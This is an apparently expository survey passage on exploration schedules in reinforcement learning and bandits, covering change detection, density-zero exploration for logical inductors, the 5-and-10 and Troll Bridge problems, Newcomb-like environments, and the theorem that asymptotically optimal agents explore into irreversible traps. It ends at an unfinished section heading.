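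Mendelson and Tadmor proved that sliding-window UCB has worst-case regret of at least order T^(2/3), whatever the length of the window, even if the rewards change at most once. Other algorithms achieve roughly √T on the same problems. With a short window, the agent has to keep relearning small differences between actions, and with a long one it relies on outdated results. Garivier and Moulines proved more favourable bounds for problems where the differences between actions stay fixed as T grows.

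Newer methods are designed to discard old data only when something has changed. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, combine an ordinary bandit algorithm with scheduled forced trials and a statistical test for changes in their results. The algorithm restarts when the test detects a change. The rate of forced trials depends on the planned number of steps and rises with the number of changes detected so far, so it doesn't decay over time. If rewards are a linear function of ten features, forced trials of ten well-chosen actions are enough to reveal any change, however many actions there are.

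Within each stable period, the method keeps the regret rate of the underlying algorithm, provided that changes are large enough and far enough apart. This guarantee applies to very long runs. For five actions and a million steps, the theorem's formula gives one round of five forced trials about every 850,000 steps until the first detected change. In the experiments with finitely many actions, the test also used results from the algorithm's ordinary choices, which often revealed a change before a round of forced trials was complete.

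In a separate experiment with a million steps, the test used only results from forced trials. When the agent cycled through these trials in a fixed order, the test detected an average of 13.1 out of 15.7 changes, with a mean delay of 7,482 steps. When the agent focused them on actions whose results already suggested a change, the test detected 13.9 changes on average, and the mean delay fell to 3,288 steps. Under continuous drift, the method did well when the drift was slow. When the drift was faster, a competing method that gives recent results more weight did better in two of three settings, although it also received the true amount of variation as an input.

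Guarantees for unknown changes are hard to prove correctly. MASTER, a prominent earlier method, was supposed to handle such changes without tuning, but *DARLING* (2026) identifies an error in MASTER's regret proof and suggests that it has no easy fix. *Tracking Drift* (2026) instead adjusts the strength of exploration using an estimate of how fast the environment is changing. If that estimate uses only the results of the agent's usual actions, it will miss changes that affect only other actions.

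An agent can also discard old estimates without collecting new evidence. In *Space-sampled Value Decay*, Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) found that a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network, failed to adapt to changes such as a car's engine losing power. They think this was probably because of its exploration schedule. Their remedy repeatedly picks random states and moves the estimates there a small fraction of the way towards a baseline value, so an estimate that receives no new data drifts to the baseline. This improved average reward in all six changing environments they tested, but an estimate at the baseline is accurate only if the true value is close to it. A high baseline also leads the agent to retry neglected actions, because it raises their estimated values.

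### Rare situations that matter

A decaying schedule can also fail in a fixed environment if the important decisions are rare. Suppose the exploration rate on step n is 1/n and the choice matters most on steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The rates on those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …, which add up to 1. On average, the agent will make at most one random choice across all the important steps, however long it runs.

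A separate count for powers of two would solve this, but the designer would have to know in advance that they matter. A slower schedule doesn't solve it in general, because it can still miss rarer events, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. For example, a rate of 1/ln n has an infinite sum over the powers of two, but a finite sum over the steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before. The same happens with any rate that falls to zero, because it must eventually fall below 1/2, later below 1/4, then below 1/8 and so on, and the rates at those steps have a finite sum.

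Scott Garrabrant's density-zero exploration deals with every such sequence that an efficient program can recognise. It was meant for agents that use a logical inductor, an idealised reasoner that sets probabilities like market prices, so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit it without limit. A trader in this market could bet heavily that a good action would turn out badly. The agent would then avoid the action, so nobody would find out the result and the trader would never lose the bet. The 5-and-10 problem, a thought experiment in agent foundations, involves a similar self-confirming belief. Random trials of the action settle the trader's bets. With an exploration rate of 1/n at step n, a trader who bets against the good action on every step eventually runs out of money, but one who bets only on steps that are powers of two may lose only a finite amount.

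The construction gives each recognisable set of steps its own schedule. Let X be a set of steps whose members an efficient program can identify, such as the powers of two, the even numbers or the primes. Define X_n as 1/k if step n is the k-th member of X, and as 0 if n is not in X. Then give every such set a weight p(X) above zero, so that the weights add up to 1. The exploration rate on step n is

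ε_n = Σ p(X) X_n,

where the sum runs over all the sets.

The agent never stops exploring on any of these sets, because its exploration rate on the k-th member of X is at least p(X)/k. These rates add up to infinity however small p(X) is, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite.

The overall rate still falls to zero. For example, it eventually stays below 2%. Some finite group of sets has weights that add up to more than 99%. Each of their schedules falls to zero, so after some step they contribute less than 1% in total. The remaining sets always contribute less than 1% in total, because their weights add up to less than 1% and no X_n exceeds 1. The same argument works for any target. If actions have only short-term effects, the agent's loss per step from exploring therefore also falls to zero.

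Sequences of steps with too little exploration still exist, as they do for every decaying rate, but no efficient program can identify them, so a trader that has to run efficiently can't bet only on those steps.

The guarantee has little practical value. Suppose the powers of two get a weight of 0.01, which is generous given how many sets must share the total. The first million steps include 20 powers of two, counting 1, and the schedule for that set adds only 0.036 expected random choices across them. It reaches one expected random choice only after about 10^43 powers of two. The agent would also have to approximate a sum over an infinite list of programs at every step. Density-zero exploration shows that the two requirements are compatible, but an engineer who knows which rare situations matter would do much better to give those a high exploration rate.

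### When the agent finds out late whether it explored

The obvious proof that density-zero exploration produces infinitely many random trials on every such set uses the logical inductor's own market, but a difficulty with this proof came up in 2018. Suppose the market puts the probability of exploration on the k-th step of some set at about 1/k, but the agent explores there only finitely often. A trader could sell contracts that pay $1 if the agent explores. It would collect about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … dollars, a sum that grows without limit, while paying out only a finite amount. Since no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor this way, the agent must explore infinitely often.

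The argument breaks down if contracts on whether the agent explored settle only after a long delay. A trader that keeps selling builds up an unlimited number of unsettled contracts, any of which might still cost it a dollar. It could avoid this by waiting for each contract to settle before selling another, but then it sells too rarely. If the contract for the k-th step settles just before the 2k-th, the trader can sell on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its income is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds $2, so there is no contradiction. Most other results about logical inductors don't have this problem, because the trader's profit per opportunity doesn't shrink while it waits.

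The objector later withdrew the objection because a mild extra assumption repairs the proof. The assumption is that A contains a sparser set B that an efficient program can recognise and whose steps are far enough apart for each result to arrive before the next step of B. Density-zero exploration gives B its own schedule, so the exploration rate on the k-th step of B is at least p(B)/k. The trader can therefore wait for each result and still earn an unlimited amount. Exploration must then happen infinitely often on B, and therefore also on A.

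The repair delays the guarantee even further. In the example, the k-th step in B is the 2^(k−1)-th step in A, so the agent has to pass more than 10^29 steps of A before it reaches the hundredth step of B.

### Situations that occur only once

Everything so far assumes that the agent repeatedly meets the same situation, or at least a recognisable kind of situation. In large problems, most situations occur only once. If the agent counts visits to each situation, n is always 1 for these, and a rate of 0.5/n stays at 0.5. If it uses a single clock for all situations, the rate falls, but these situations still get only one trial. Neither method gives an accurate estimate for an individual situation, so accuracy depends on how well the agent generalises between situations.

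Generalising across situations can give accurate estimates. Suppose the agent with five actions meets a million different situations once each and explores at a constant rate of 1%. It then has about 2,000 forced trials of each non-greedy action, each from a different situation. If the action's mean reward is a linear function of ten known features, a regression on these trials typically predicts that mean to within about 0.035. If the relationship is not linear, some of the regression's error remains no matter how many trials the agent adds.

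The average error can also be small when the error for a rare kind of situation is much larger. If that kind makes up one in a thousand situations, only about two of the 2,000 trials come from it. The model's predictions for it then depend almost entirely on its resemblance to other kinds, and two results are too few to show whether the resemblance holds. The problem is worse with neural networks. Störck and colleagues note that their estimates for states the agent hasn't visited can take arbitrary values, too high as well as too low.

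An agent could explore where it expects to learn most, instead of basing its exploration on elapsed time or visit counts. Cohen and colleagues describe such methods as among the few known to work in general environments, where situations need not repeat. One such agent, Inq, assigns a probability to each possible model of its environment and explores more often when it expects the results to change those probabilities a lot. Its exploration dies out because there is only a finite amount to learn, so the decay depends on what the agent still doesn't know. But Inq has to consider every environment that a computer could simulate, and real agents can only approximate this.

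## Whether a forced trial shows what a chosen action would do

More trials improve an estimate only if they measure the quantity being estimated. An agent that learns from forced exploration uses the results of actions it took at random to predict what would happen if it took them on purpose. This works if the reward depends only on the situation and the action. A slot machine, for example, has the same odds whatever made the player pull the lever.

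The reward may also depend on what the agent was likely to do. Write r(a, π) for the mean reward of action a when the agent's policy is π. An agent that follows π and occasionally makes a forced trial of a is estimating r(a, π). But to decide whether to switch to a permanently, it needs r(a, π_a), where π_a is the policy of always taking a. In the bandits of the earlier sections, the two are equal. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study problems in which they can differ.

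### The 5-and-10 problem

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill and cares only about the money. The agent relies on a logical inductor, the idealised market of the previous section. At each step, it looks up the market's expected payoff if it takes the five and if it takes the ten, then takes the bill with the higher expected payoff.

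These expectations are the prices of conditional contracts. A contract on the payoff from the 10 settles only if the agent takes the 10. Otherwise, traders get their money back. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and uses it to hold the expected payoff of the 5 at about $5 and that of the 10 at about $0. The agent takes the 5. The trader's bet on the 5 was accurate, and the bet on the 10 never settles, like the bets against good actions in the previous section. The other traders have too little money to move the prices, so the agent can take the 5 forever.

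An agent that relies on logical proof can still make this error. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that knows its own program and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the 5 it gets x, and if it takes the 10 it gets y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the 5 because of Löb's theorem, by which a proof system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

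Let P be the statement that if the agent takes the 5, it gets $5, and if it takes the 10, it gets $0. If the agent proved P, it would take the 5 and get $5, so the first half of P would be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove P. The agent then takes the 5 because of this proof, even though the second half of P is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10.

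This problem arises in practice in decision markets, where experts forecast the results of each option and a decision-maker uses the forecasts to choose. Nobody can score the forecasts for the rejected options. According to *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), giving the experts proper incentives requires the decision-maker to choose partly at random, and so sometimes to take an option that the forecasts rate as worse. The paper proposes that experts instead forecast something related that people can observe whatever the decision.

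### How forced exploration repairs it

The repair adds two rules to the market-based agent. If the market assigns a probability below ε to the agent taking the 5, the agent takes the 5, and the same rule applies to the 10. The agent compares the expected payoffs only when neither rule applies. Once the market's probability that the agent will take the 5 is close enough to 1, the agent takes the 10 and gets $10. The wealthy trader, who bet on $0, eventually loses too much to hold the price down, and the agent converges to taking the 10 on all but a fraction ε of the steps. Density-zero exploration achieves the same result with an exploration rate that falls to zero.

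These rules are deterministic, but they behave as if they were random. *What Would I Do? Self-Prediction in Simple Algorithms* (Garrabrant, 2020) describes a program that goes left whenever the market's probability of its going left is below p, and otherwise goes right. Any stable prediction other than p would make itself wrong, so in the long run the program goes left with probability p and the market can't predict when.

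The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if it could tell it was not about to explore, it could treat ordinary steps as a different case and ignore what it had learned from the forced ones. It could go on believing that the 10 is worthless whenever it takes a bill by choice. But an action that surprises the agent may surprise everyone else too, and their reactions may partly determine whether the action is good or bad.

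### Rewards that depend on a prediction

Suppose the agent receives the bill it takes plus $100 times the market's probability that it would take the $5 bill. An agent that reliably takes the $5 bill then earns about $105 per step, while one that reliably takes the $10 bill earns about $10. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* uses this example, with the payoffs scaled down, as a version of Newcomb's problem. In the original problem, a predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the player not to take a second box, which holds a small sum.

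With an exploration rate of 1%, the payoffs are as follows.

| Agent's usual choice | Market's probability of the 5 | Payoff if it takes the 5 | Payoff if it takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 5 | 0.99 | $104 | $109 |
| the 10 | 0.01 | $6 | $11 |

An agent that usually takes the 5 learns from its forced trials that the 10 pays $5 more, so it switches. The market comes to expect the agent to take the 10, and the bonus shrinks to $1. Forced trials of the 5 now pay only $6, so the agent doesn't switch back. It ends up with $11 on most steps instead of $104.

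All of the agent's estimates were correct, and it is perfectly calibrated under the first section's definition of counterfactual calibration, which holds the agent's policy fixed. But it learned the reward for taking the 10 as an agent that usually takes the 5, and then used that estimate to choose its usual action.

Bell and colleagues proved that if an agent becomes greedy in the limit, and its estimates become accurate for any policy it settles on, then it can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one whose every action is best given that the agent follows that policy. SARSA and Q-learning meet the accuracy condition if they explore infinitely often, use suitable step sizes and face rewards that change continuously with the policy. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes only the closed box with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average. The best policy is p = 1, but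 an agent that is greedy in the limit with infinite exploration (GLIE) can settle only on p = 0, the worst policy.

In some problems, such an agent never settles on one action. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death, who knows the traveller's policy but not the day's choice, picks a city using the same probabilities. Surviving earns 10 and dying earns 0. The best policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns 5 on average. An ε-greedy agent that goes to its preferred city 99% of the time earns only about 0.2 on average, because Death is nearly always there too. Its rare trips to the other city earn 9.9 on average, so it eventually comes to prefer that city. Death then usually goes there as well, and the agent eventually switches back.

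The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an imitator. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The opponent tries to predict the agent's move and copy it, but can't foresee forced trials. If the agent usually cooperates, a forced defection earns 3 instead of 2, so the agent learns to defect. The imitator then learns to expect defection and also defects, so both get 1. After that, a forced trial of cooperation earns 0.

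In these cases the predictor knows the agent's habits but can't foresee its random forced trials. A predictor that could foresee them would pay the bonus before a forced trial of the 5 and withhold it before a forced trial of the 10. The forced trials would then lead the agent to the better choice.

Demski and Garrabrant give a more everyday example, in which an agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's program. A theft that happens only as a rare random trial may benefit the agent, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. But the interviewer won't hire an agent that steals as a matter of policy.

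### Troll Bridge

In Troll Bridge, the reward depends on why the agent acts. The agent can stay on its side of a river, which is worth 0.5, or cross a bridge, which is worth 1. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it is exploring, and crossing is then worth 0. With these payoffs, which come from *Musings on Exploration* (2018), the argument against forced exploration goes like this:

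1. The agent crosses only if it expects more than 0.5 from crossing or if its exploration rule makes it cross.
2. At the start, it expects less than 0.5.
3. Its first crossing is therefore a forced trial, and it gets 0.
4. This result lowers its estimate, so the next crossing is a forced trial too, and so is every later one.
5. The agent never crosses by choice, although crossing by choice would always be worth 1.

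The second premise does much of the work. An agent that starts out expecting 0.8 crosses at once, gets 1 and keeps crossing.

*Troll Bridge* (2019), which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, gives a version in which the starting beliefs make no difference. It applies to agents that reason about their own programs and believe whatever they can prove. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent is exploring or if the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent can reason as follows:

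1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion.
2. The agent would then expect more from staying, so it would cross only if it was exploring or if its logic was inconsistent.
3. In both cases the troll would blow up the bridge.
4. A proof that crossing leads to an explosion would therefore make the statement true.
5. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion.

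After that the agent crosses only when its exploration rule makes it. The size of the loss doesn't matter, because the agent is certain of the explosion. Even after a long record of safe crossings, an agent based on a logical inductor may find the proof and stop.

### Is the problem unfair?

One reply is that no agent should be expected to do well against this troll. As *Musings on Exploration* points out, randomised trials are a main source of causal knowledge, and the troll sabotages them. Similar trolls can defeat most bandit algorithms. For example, if an algorithm adds a bonus for what it might learn from a trial, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the bonus is large. It could even target people who cross just to see what happens.

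*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) accepts this reply for the simple version, where failure depends on the agent's initial beliefs, but rejects it for the logical version, where every agent of the given kind fails even though it could cross safely. This distinction seems right. The reply also doesn't address the security guard example, since the interviewer isn't trying to sabotage anyone's experiments and only wants to know how the applicant usually behaves.

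### Making exploration predictable

If forced trials mislead because they surprise others, the agent could announce them, and others would then respond as they would to a settled habit. *Predictable Exploration* (2017) raises two problems with this. If the agent can also foresee its trials, it again knows on ordinary steps that it won't take the other action, and its beliefs about that action may again be arbitrary. And in a prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who knows that the agent is about to cooperate can defect, so the agent would learn that cooperating leads to a bad outcome.

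To address the second difficulty, the post proposes trying out policies instead of single actions. For example, the agent could cooperate with a slightly higher probability than it assigns to the opponent cooperating. An opponent who predicts this has a reason to cooperate, but simple opponents may defect anyway, and shrewd ones may hold out for a more generous policy.

The post suggests addressing the first difficulty by moving exploration to an early stage of reasoning. The agent runs its logical inductor for a short time and uses this early market to choose a policy, with some forced exploration. It then runs the market for longer and uses the chosen policy to turn the later beliefs into an action. The early market can't predict the exploration, so its bets on every option get settled, while other agents that have reasoned for longer can predict it and respond. However, the agent makes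 its most important choice when it is less informed, and nobody has worked out how early is too early. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018) adds that the agent knows by the later stage whether exploration took place. If it uses the later market to estimate what an untaken action would have done, the original problem returns.

### Doing without a separate exploration step

Thompson sampling is a bandit method in which the agent randomly draws one model of the world, weighted by how probable it thinks each model is, and takes the best action in that model. *Musings on Exploration* suggests that the troll can't single out exploratory crossings under this method, because the agent makes every choice in the same way. A commenter objected that the agent still randomises. The author replied that the troll needs the agent to have two distinct reasons for crossing, but conceded that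 it could blow up the bridge whenever crossing was not the agent's top-ranked action. Thompson sampling changes little in the Newcomb-like problem, because a single unexpected choice still doesn't change that step's prediction.

An agent could also experiment only when it expects the value of the information to outweigh the likely harm, as both *Musings on Exploration* and *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* recommend, partly because forced trials can be disastrous. But experiments can't settle every question about untaken actions. Suppose an agent faces a Newcomb problem in which the open box holds $1 and the closed box holds $10 only if the agent was predicted to take the closed box alone. The agent is convinced that its choice is unrelated to the prediction. If it takes only the closed box and gets $10, it concludes that taking both would have paid $11. If it takes both and gets $1, it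 concludes that the closed box alone would have paid nothing. Neither result contradicts its belief. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes extra constraints to make such judgements match the results that actually follow each choice, but doesn't work out the mathematics.

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) avoid assigning rewards to untaken actions. Their learner considers hypotheses that each recommend an action and promise a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the learner expects to get, the learner has to keep testing it, and may keep rejecting it only if the total shortfall between the promised and actual rewards keeps growing. In one example, the agent chooses between a sure 0.5 and an option that pays 1 only if the agent's program turns it down. The second option looks better whenever the agent declines it, but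 pays 0 whenever the agent accepts it. A hypothesis that promises 1 for it fails every test, so the learner ends up taking the 0.5 almost always. The theory doesn't guarantee good results when learners interact, since two of them can converge to mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma as well as to cooperation.

### Trials in simpler versions of the agent

A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* pointed out that a logical inductor doesn't have to learn from its own trials. At step n, the market has data on what happened to the agents from earlier steps, which had the same design but less computing power. A very large agent could simulate a somewhat smaller one on the 5-and-10 problem and learn from the result, even if it faced the problem only once. Each agent then has only a small chance of making a ruinous trial, and most benefit from the few that do.

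The author replied that the standard design still explores infinitely often over the whole sequence, so the total number of trials doesn't fall. The idea also assumes that an action has the same effect for the simple agent as for the more powerful one. This is plausible for picking up a bill, but less so when others predict the agent, because they may find the simple version easier to predict.

### Single acts and lasting changes

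A forced trial can mislead even if nobody is predicting anything. An action value measures the effect of departing from the current policy once, and some actions are worthwhile only if the agent keeps them up. Suppose a run is worth −1 to an unfit person because of the discomfort, but after five days of running in a row, every further daily run is worth 2. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, running every day from now on is worth about 7.7, while a single run is worth −1. If forced exploration makes the person run on a random 5% of days, five runs in a row happen about once in 9,000 years.

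The convergence theorem for GLIE schedules covers this case if the agent's state includes how many days in a row it has run. The agent can then learn the value of a fifth run, then of a fourth, and so on back to the first. If the state leaves this out, the agent treats all its runs as the same and concludes that running is bad.

Other people's expectations are harder to include in the state. Bell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same every day, and the experiment shows that careful driving prevents many accidents and makes journeys only slightly longer. A company then puts many of these cars on the road and has them all drive carefully. Other drivers learn that the cars always give way and start cutting them off. Journeys take much longer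 than in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears. People have in fact taken advantage of cautious self-driving cars in this way.

A company could measure the full effect by giving all its cars in a city the same style for long enough that people there get used to it. It would then have one result per city every few months instead of one per car every day, so an accurate estimate would be slow and expensive.

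Scoring whole policies instead of single actions removes the error in principle. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that does this on a Newcomb problem with up to $10 in the closed box and $1 in the open one. The agent took only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. But the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. An agent without that information would have to learn how the predictor responds to each policy, which it could not do from a single action the predictor didn't expect.

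## What rare forced exploration costs when harm is irreversible

In the examples so far, an agent that makes a bad forced trial loses some reward and can then choose again. A trap is a state or loss from which the agent cannot recover, and a single trial can lead to one. *Musings on Exploration* names launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits as actions no agent should explore. An agent with a GLIE schedule will eventually try such an action if it keeps having the opportunity.

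### The trap argument

The argument rests on three premises:

1. The agent keeps returning to a certain state for as long as it avoids irreversible harm.
2. If it returns infinitely often, its GLIE schedule makes it take every action there infinitely often.
3. One of those actions causes irreversible harm with probability at least p each time, where p is fixed and above zero.

The chance of getting through k trials of that action unharmed is at most (1 − p)^k, which goes to zero as k grows. If p is 0.01, the chance is at most 37% for 100 trials and 0.004% for 1,000. The agent therefore comes to harm with probability 1.

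With m actions, an ε-greedy agent takes the dangerous one with probability at least ε/m on each visit. If that action causes harm with probability p, the chance of harm on each visit is at least pε/m. When the sum of ε over all visits is infinite, the sum of pε/m is too, because p/m is a positive constant. Any schedule that decays slowly enough to ensure infinitely many trials of a harmless action therefore also ensures that the harm eventually occurs. Better estimates don't help, because the agent takes whichever action is randomly selected, even one it correctly believes to be fatal.

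The convergence theorem for GLIE schedules avoids this conclusion only by assuming that the agent can reach every state from every other, which rules out traps. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption is riskier than an ordinary simplification. An algorithm that assumes normally distributed noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has another shape, but one that assumes there are no traps can fail catastrophically when there is one. The usual setting for agents based on logical inductors also leaves out traps because, as *Musings on Exploration* points out, it scores each round separately and so cannot represent a loss that carries over into later rounds.

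A trapped agent still technically satisfies the GLIE definition. It visited the states outside the trap only finitely often, so the infinite-exploration condition does not apply to them.

### The risk in a realistic number of visits

"With probability 1" says nothing about when. Suppose a state has five actions, one of which is always fatal, and the agent never judges that one best. With an exploration rate of 0.5/n on the n-th visit, the agent takes the fatal action with probability 0.1/n. It survives N visits with probability

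(1 − 0.1/1) × (1 − 0.1/2) × … × (1 − 0.1/N),

which is close to 0.94/N^0.1 for large N. For a million visits this is about 24%, so the agent has a 76% chance of having taken the fatal action by then. The table compares this schedule with four others.

| Exploration rate | Fatal action taken within 100 visits | Within a million visits | GLIE? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/n | 41% | 76% | yes |
| 0.5/√n | 85% | over 99.9% | yes |
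| 0.01 throughout | 18% | over 99.9% | no |
| 0.5/n² | 16% | 16% | no |
| 0.01/n² | 0.3% | 0.3% | no |

Much of the risk comes early, because an agent on a decaying schedule makes most of its random choices when it has had the least chance to learn which actions are dangerous. Under the 0.5/n schedule, one agent in ten takes the fatal action on its first visit, and half have taken it after about 530 visits. Methods without random choices can be worse. UCB1, for example, first takes each action once, so it takes the fatal one within five visits.

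The last two schedules cap the risk because their rates have a finite sum. A designer can lower the cap as far as they like by choosing a smaller constant, but the agent then stops learning too. A uniform random choice is as likely to pick the fatal action as any other non-greedy action, so under 0.01/n² each harmless alternative also has only a 0.3% chance of ever getting a forced trial. A schedule that gives each alternative three forced trials on average leaves the agent only about a 5% chance of avoiding the fatal action. As long as the fatal action is on the list from which the agent picks at random, no schedule can lower the chance that the agent tries it without also lowering the chance that it tries each harmless alternative.

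The result is less alarming if each trial carries only a small risk. If the dangerous action kills the agent 1% of the time, an agent with the 0.5/n schedule has a 1.4% chance of dying within a million visits, and the chance reaches one half only after about 10^301 visits. Harm is still certain in the limit, but a designer would care much more about the 1.4% risk over the first million visits.

### More states and more agents

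These figures are for one agent and one dangerous state. Counting visits separately for each state helps an agent explore remote parts of a problem, but it also increases the agent's exposure to traps, because the exploration rate starts again at 0.5 in every new state. If an agent passes once through each of 100 states, and one of the five actions in each state is fatal, it survives with probability 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If the exploration rate depended on a single step count shared by all states, the agent would survive with probability 59%.

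A single clock gives the most protection against dangers that take several wrong moves to reach. Suppose a fatal accident requires two particular random choices in a row, each with probability 0.1/n in episode n. The probability of making both choices, summed over all episodes, is 0.016, so the agent will probably never have the accident. It will also probably miss any reward that takes two such choices to reach, while separate counts would let it find that reward.

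Running many copies of an agent multiplies the risk in a similar way. If ten agents each keep their own count under the 0.5/n schedule, the chance that at least one takes the fatal action is 65% on the first visit and 99.5% within 100 visits each. If they share one count, the risk over the same 1,000 visits is 53%. Sharing can also help after the harm occurs if only the agent that caused it is destroyed, because the operators can then remove the action from the other nine agents' options. It doesn't help if the harm destroys something all ten depend on.

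### Agents that explore more cleverly

Cohen and colleagues proved that no exploration method that guarantees optimal long-run behaviour in every environment can both learn everything useful and avoid the traps. This applies even to methods less crude than making random choices.

The setting is far more general than the lookup tables of the GLIE theorem. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and both may depend on everything that has happened so far. Situations need not repeat, and the environment never resets. The only restriction is that a computer must be able to calculate the environment's probabilities. A policy's value is a weighted average of its future rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1.

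An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between the best achievable value and the value of its own policy goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero. Both standards measure the gap from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent in a trap meets them easily because no policy could do better from there. They are therefore weaker than a bound on regret, which compares the agent with the best it could have done from the start.

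Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, proved that Inq, the agent that explores more when it expects to learn more, meets the strong standard if it does not become increasingly farsighted. They note that no deterministic agent can meet this standard, whereas a randomised agent can explore less and less often without ever stopping, as under a GLIE schedule.

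The theorem about harm applies to any event, such as the agent's destruction. An event is accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Under the theorem, with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either causes the event or reaches a position where the event is no longer accessible. Cohen and colleagues proved the same for weakly optimal agents and events that are accessible in a fixed share of all steps.

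An agent that can no longer cause its own destruction is called "incapacitated". The term fits a pilot, who can't lose the ability to crash without also losing the ability to fly. It would be odd for a chess program, which loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself.

The proof depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the "Try Everything" lemma. It states that the agent follows every computable course of action, for any number of steps, infinitely often from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The idea of the proof is as follows:

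1. Suppose the agent tries something only nine times, although it keeps having the opportunity.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the tenth trial, after which every reward is 1 forever. Cohen and colleagues call this "going to heaven".
3. The agent never makes the tenth trial, so it sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way.
4. In the second environment, the best achievable value is 1 whenever the agent could complete the tenth trial. The agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin.
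5. The gap therefore never closes in the second environment, and the agent is not asymptotically optimal after all.

The same reasoning applies to any other finite number of trials. Once the agent tries everything infinitely often, the trap argument applies again. Each attempt at the destructive course of action has at least a fixed probability of success, so one eventually succeeds.

Step 4 needs the "No Heaven" assumption that the agent's value in the real environment does not come arbitrarily close to 1. An agent already getting nearly the maximum reward forever could stop exploring, because no imagined heaven could be much better. The assumption allows the maximum reward to occur infinitely often, as long as it does not fill nearly all of the future that the agent cares about. A designer could deliberately violate the assumption by giving an agent nearly the maximum reward from some point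 on, but this would amount to freezing its policy.

Cohen and colleagues also ran Inq and two weakly optimal agents on a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step after the agent entered it. One of the weakly optimal agents uses Thompson sampling, and the other, BayesExp, explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough. All three agents explored until they fell into traps.

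### Whether prior knowledge removes the need for trials

The imagined heavens are a weak point in the argument because nobody believes in them, as a commenter objected below *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen's post about the result. The theorem concerns agents that must do well in any possible universe, including one whose laws of physics change tomorrow. People know this won't happen. They try new foods and meet new people with a fairly good idea of what to expect, so they may be able to act optimally without exhaustive trials.

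Cohen agreed that an optimal policy exists for the real environment and that someone could follow it. But he replied that people are only "pretty sure" the laws of physics will stay the same. Under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, he said, an agent has to choose between giving up knowledge, perhaps including knowledge of good policies, and destroying itself. Slowing down research in a field because it might turn up something catastrophic would be choosing safety over knowledge.

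The objection does limit what the theorem implies, because an agent that rules out some environments in advance doesn't have to try everything. The theorem doesn't show that such an agent is wrong, but the agent gives up the guarantee and loses out if the real environment is among those it ruled out. Cohen and colleagues report that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. Nearly everyone would rule out that possibility, but it is much less clear what one may rule out with a new drug or an unfamiliar machine.

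*Musings on Exploration* is more optimistic that an agent can recognise traps without falling into them. Small nuclear tests in uninhabited places, together with modelling, can show that firing a whole arsenal would be a disaster. If a very powerful particle accelerator might destroy the universe, the physics responsible would presumably leave signs at lower energies. A trap that could not be told apart from a harmless action until someone took it would need a special law, and a reasoner who prefers simple explanations gives such laws little weight.

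A commenter on that post disagreed that such clues are always available, and described a scenario they thought consistent with known physics. In it, the universe will eventually become uninhabitable, a controlled collapse of the vacuum is the only escape, and only experiments that might trigger an uncontrolled collapse can show how to control it. The scenario is remote, but the same problem arises whenever the only informative test is as dangerous as the action being tested.

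Cohen and colleagues point to childhood as a source of prior knowledge. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly free of traps, so that the child may break an arm while exploring, but not its neck. By the time this protection ends, the child should be able to recognise which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to investigate.

### When a Bayesian agent stops exploring

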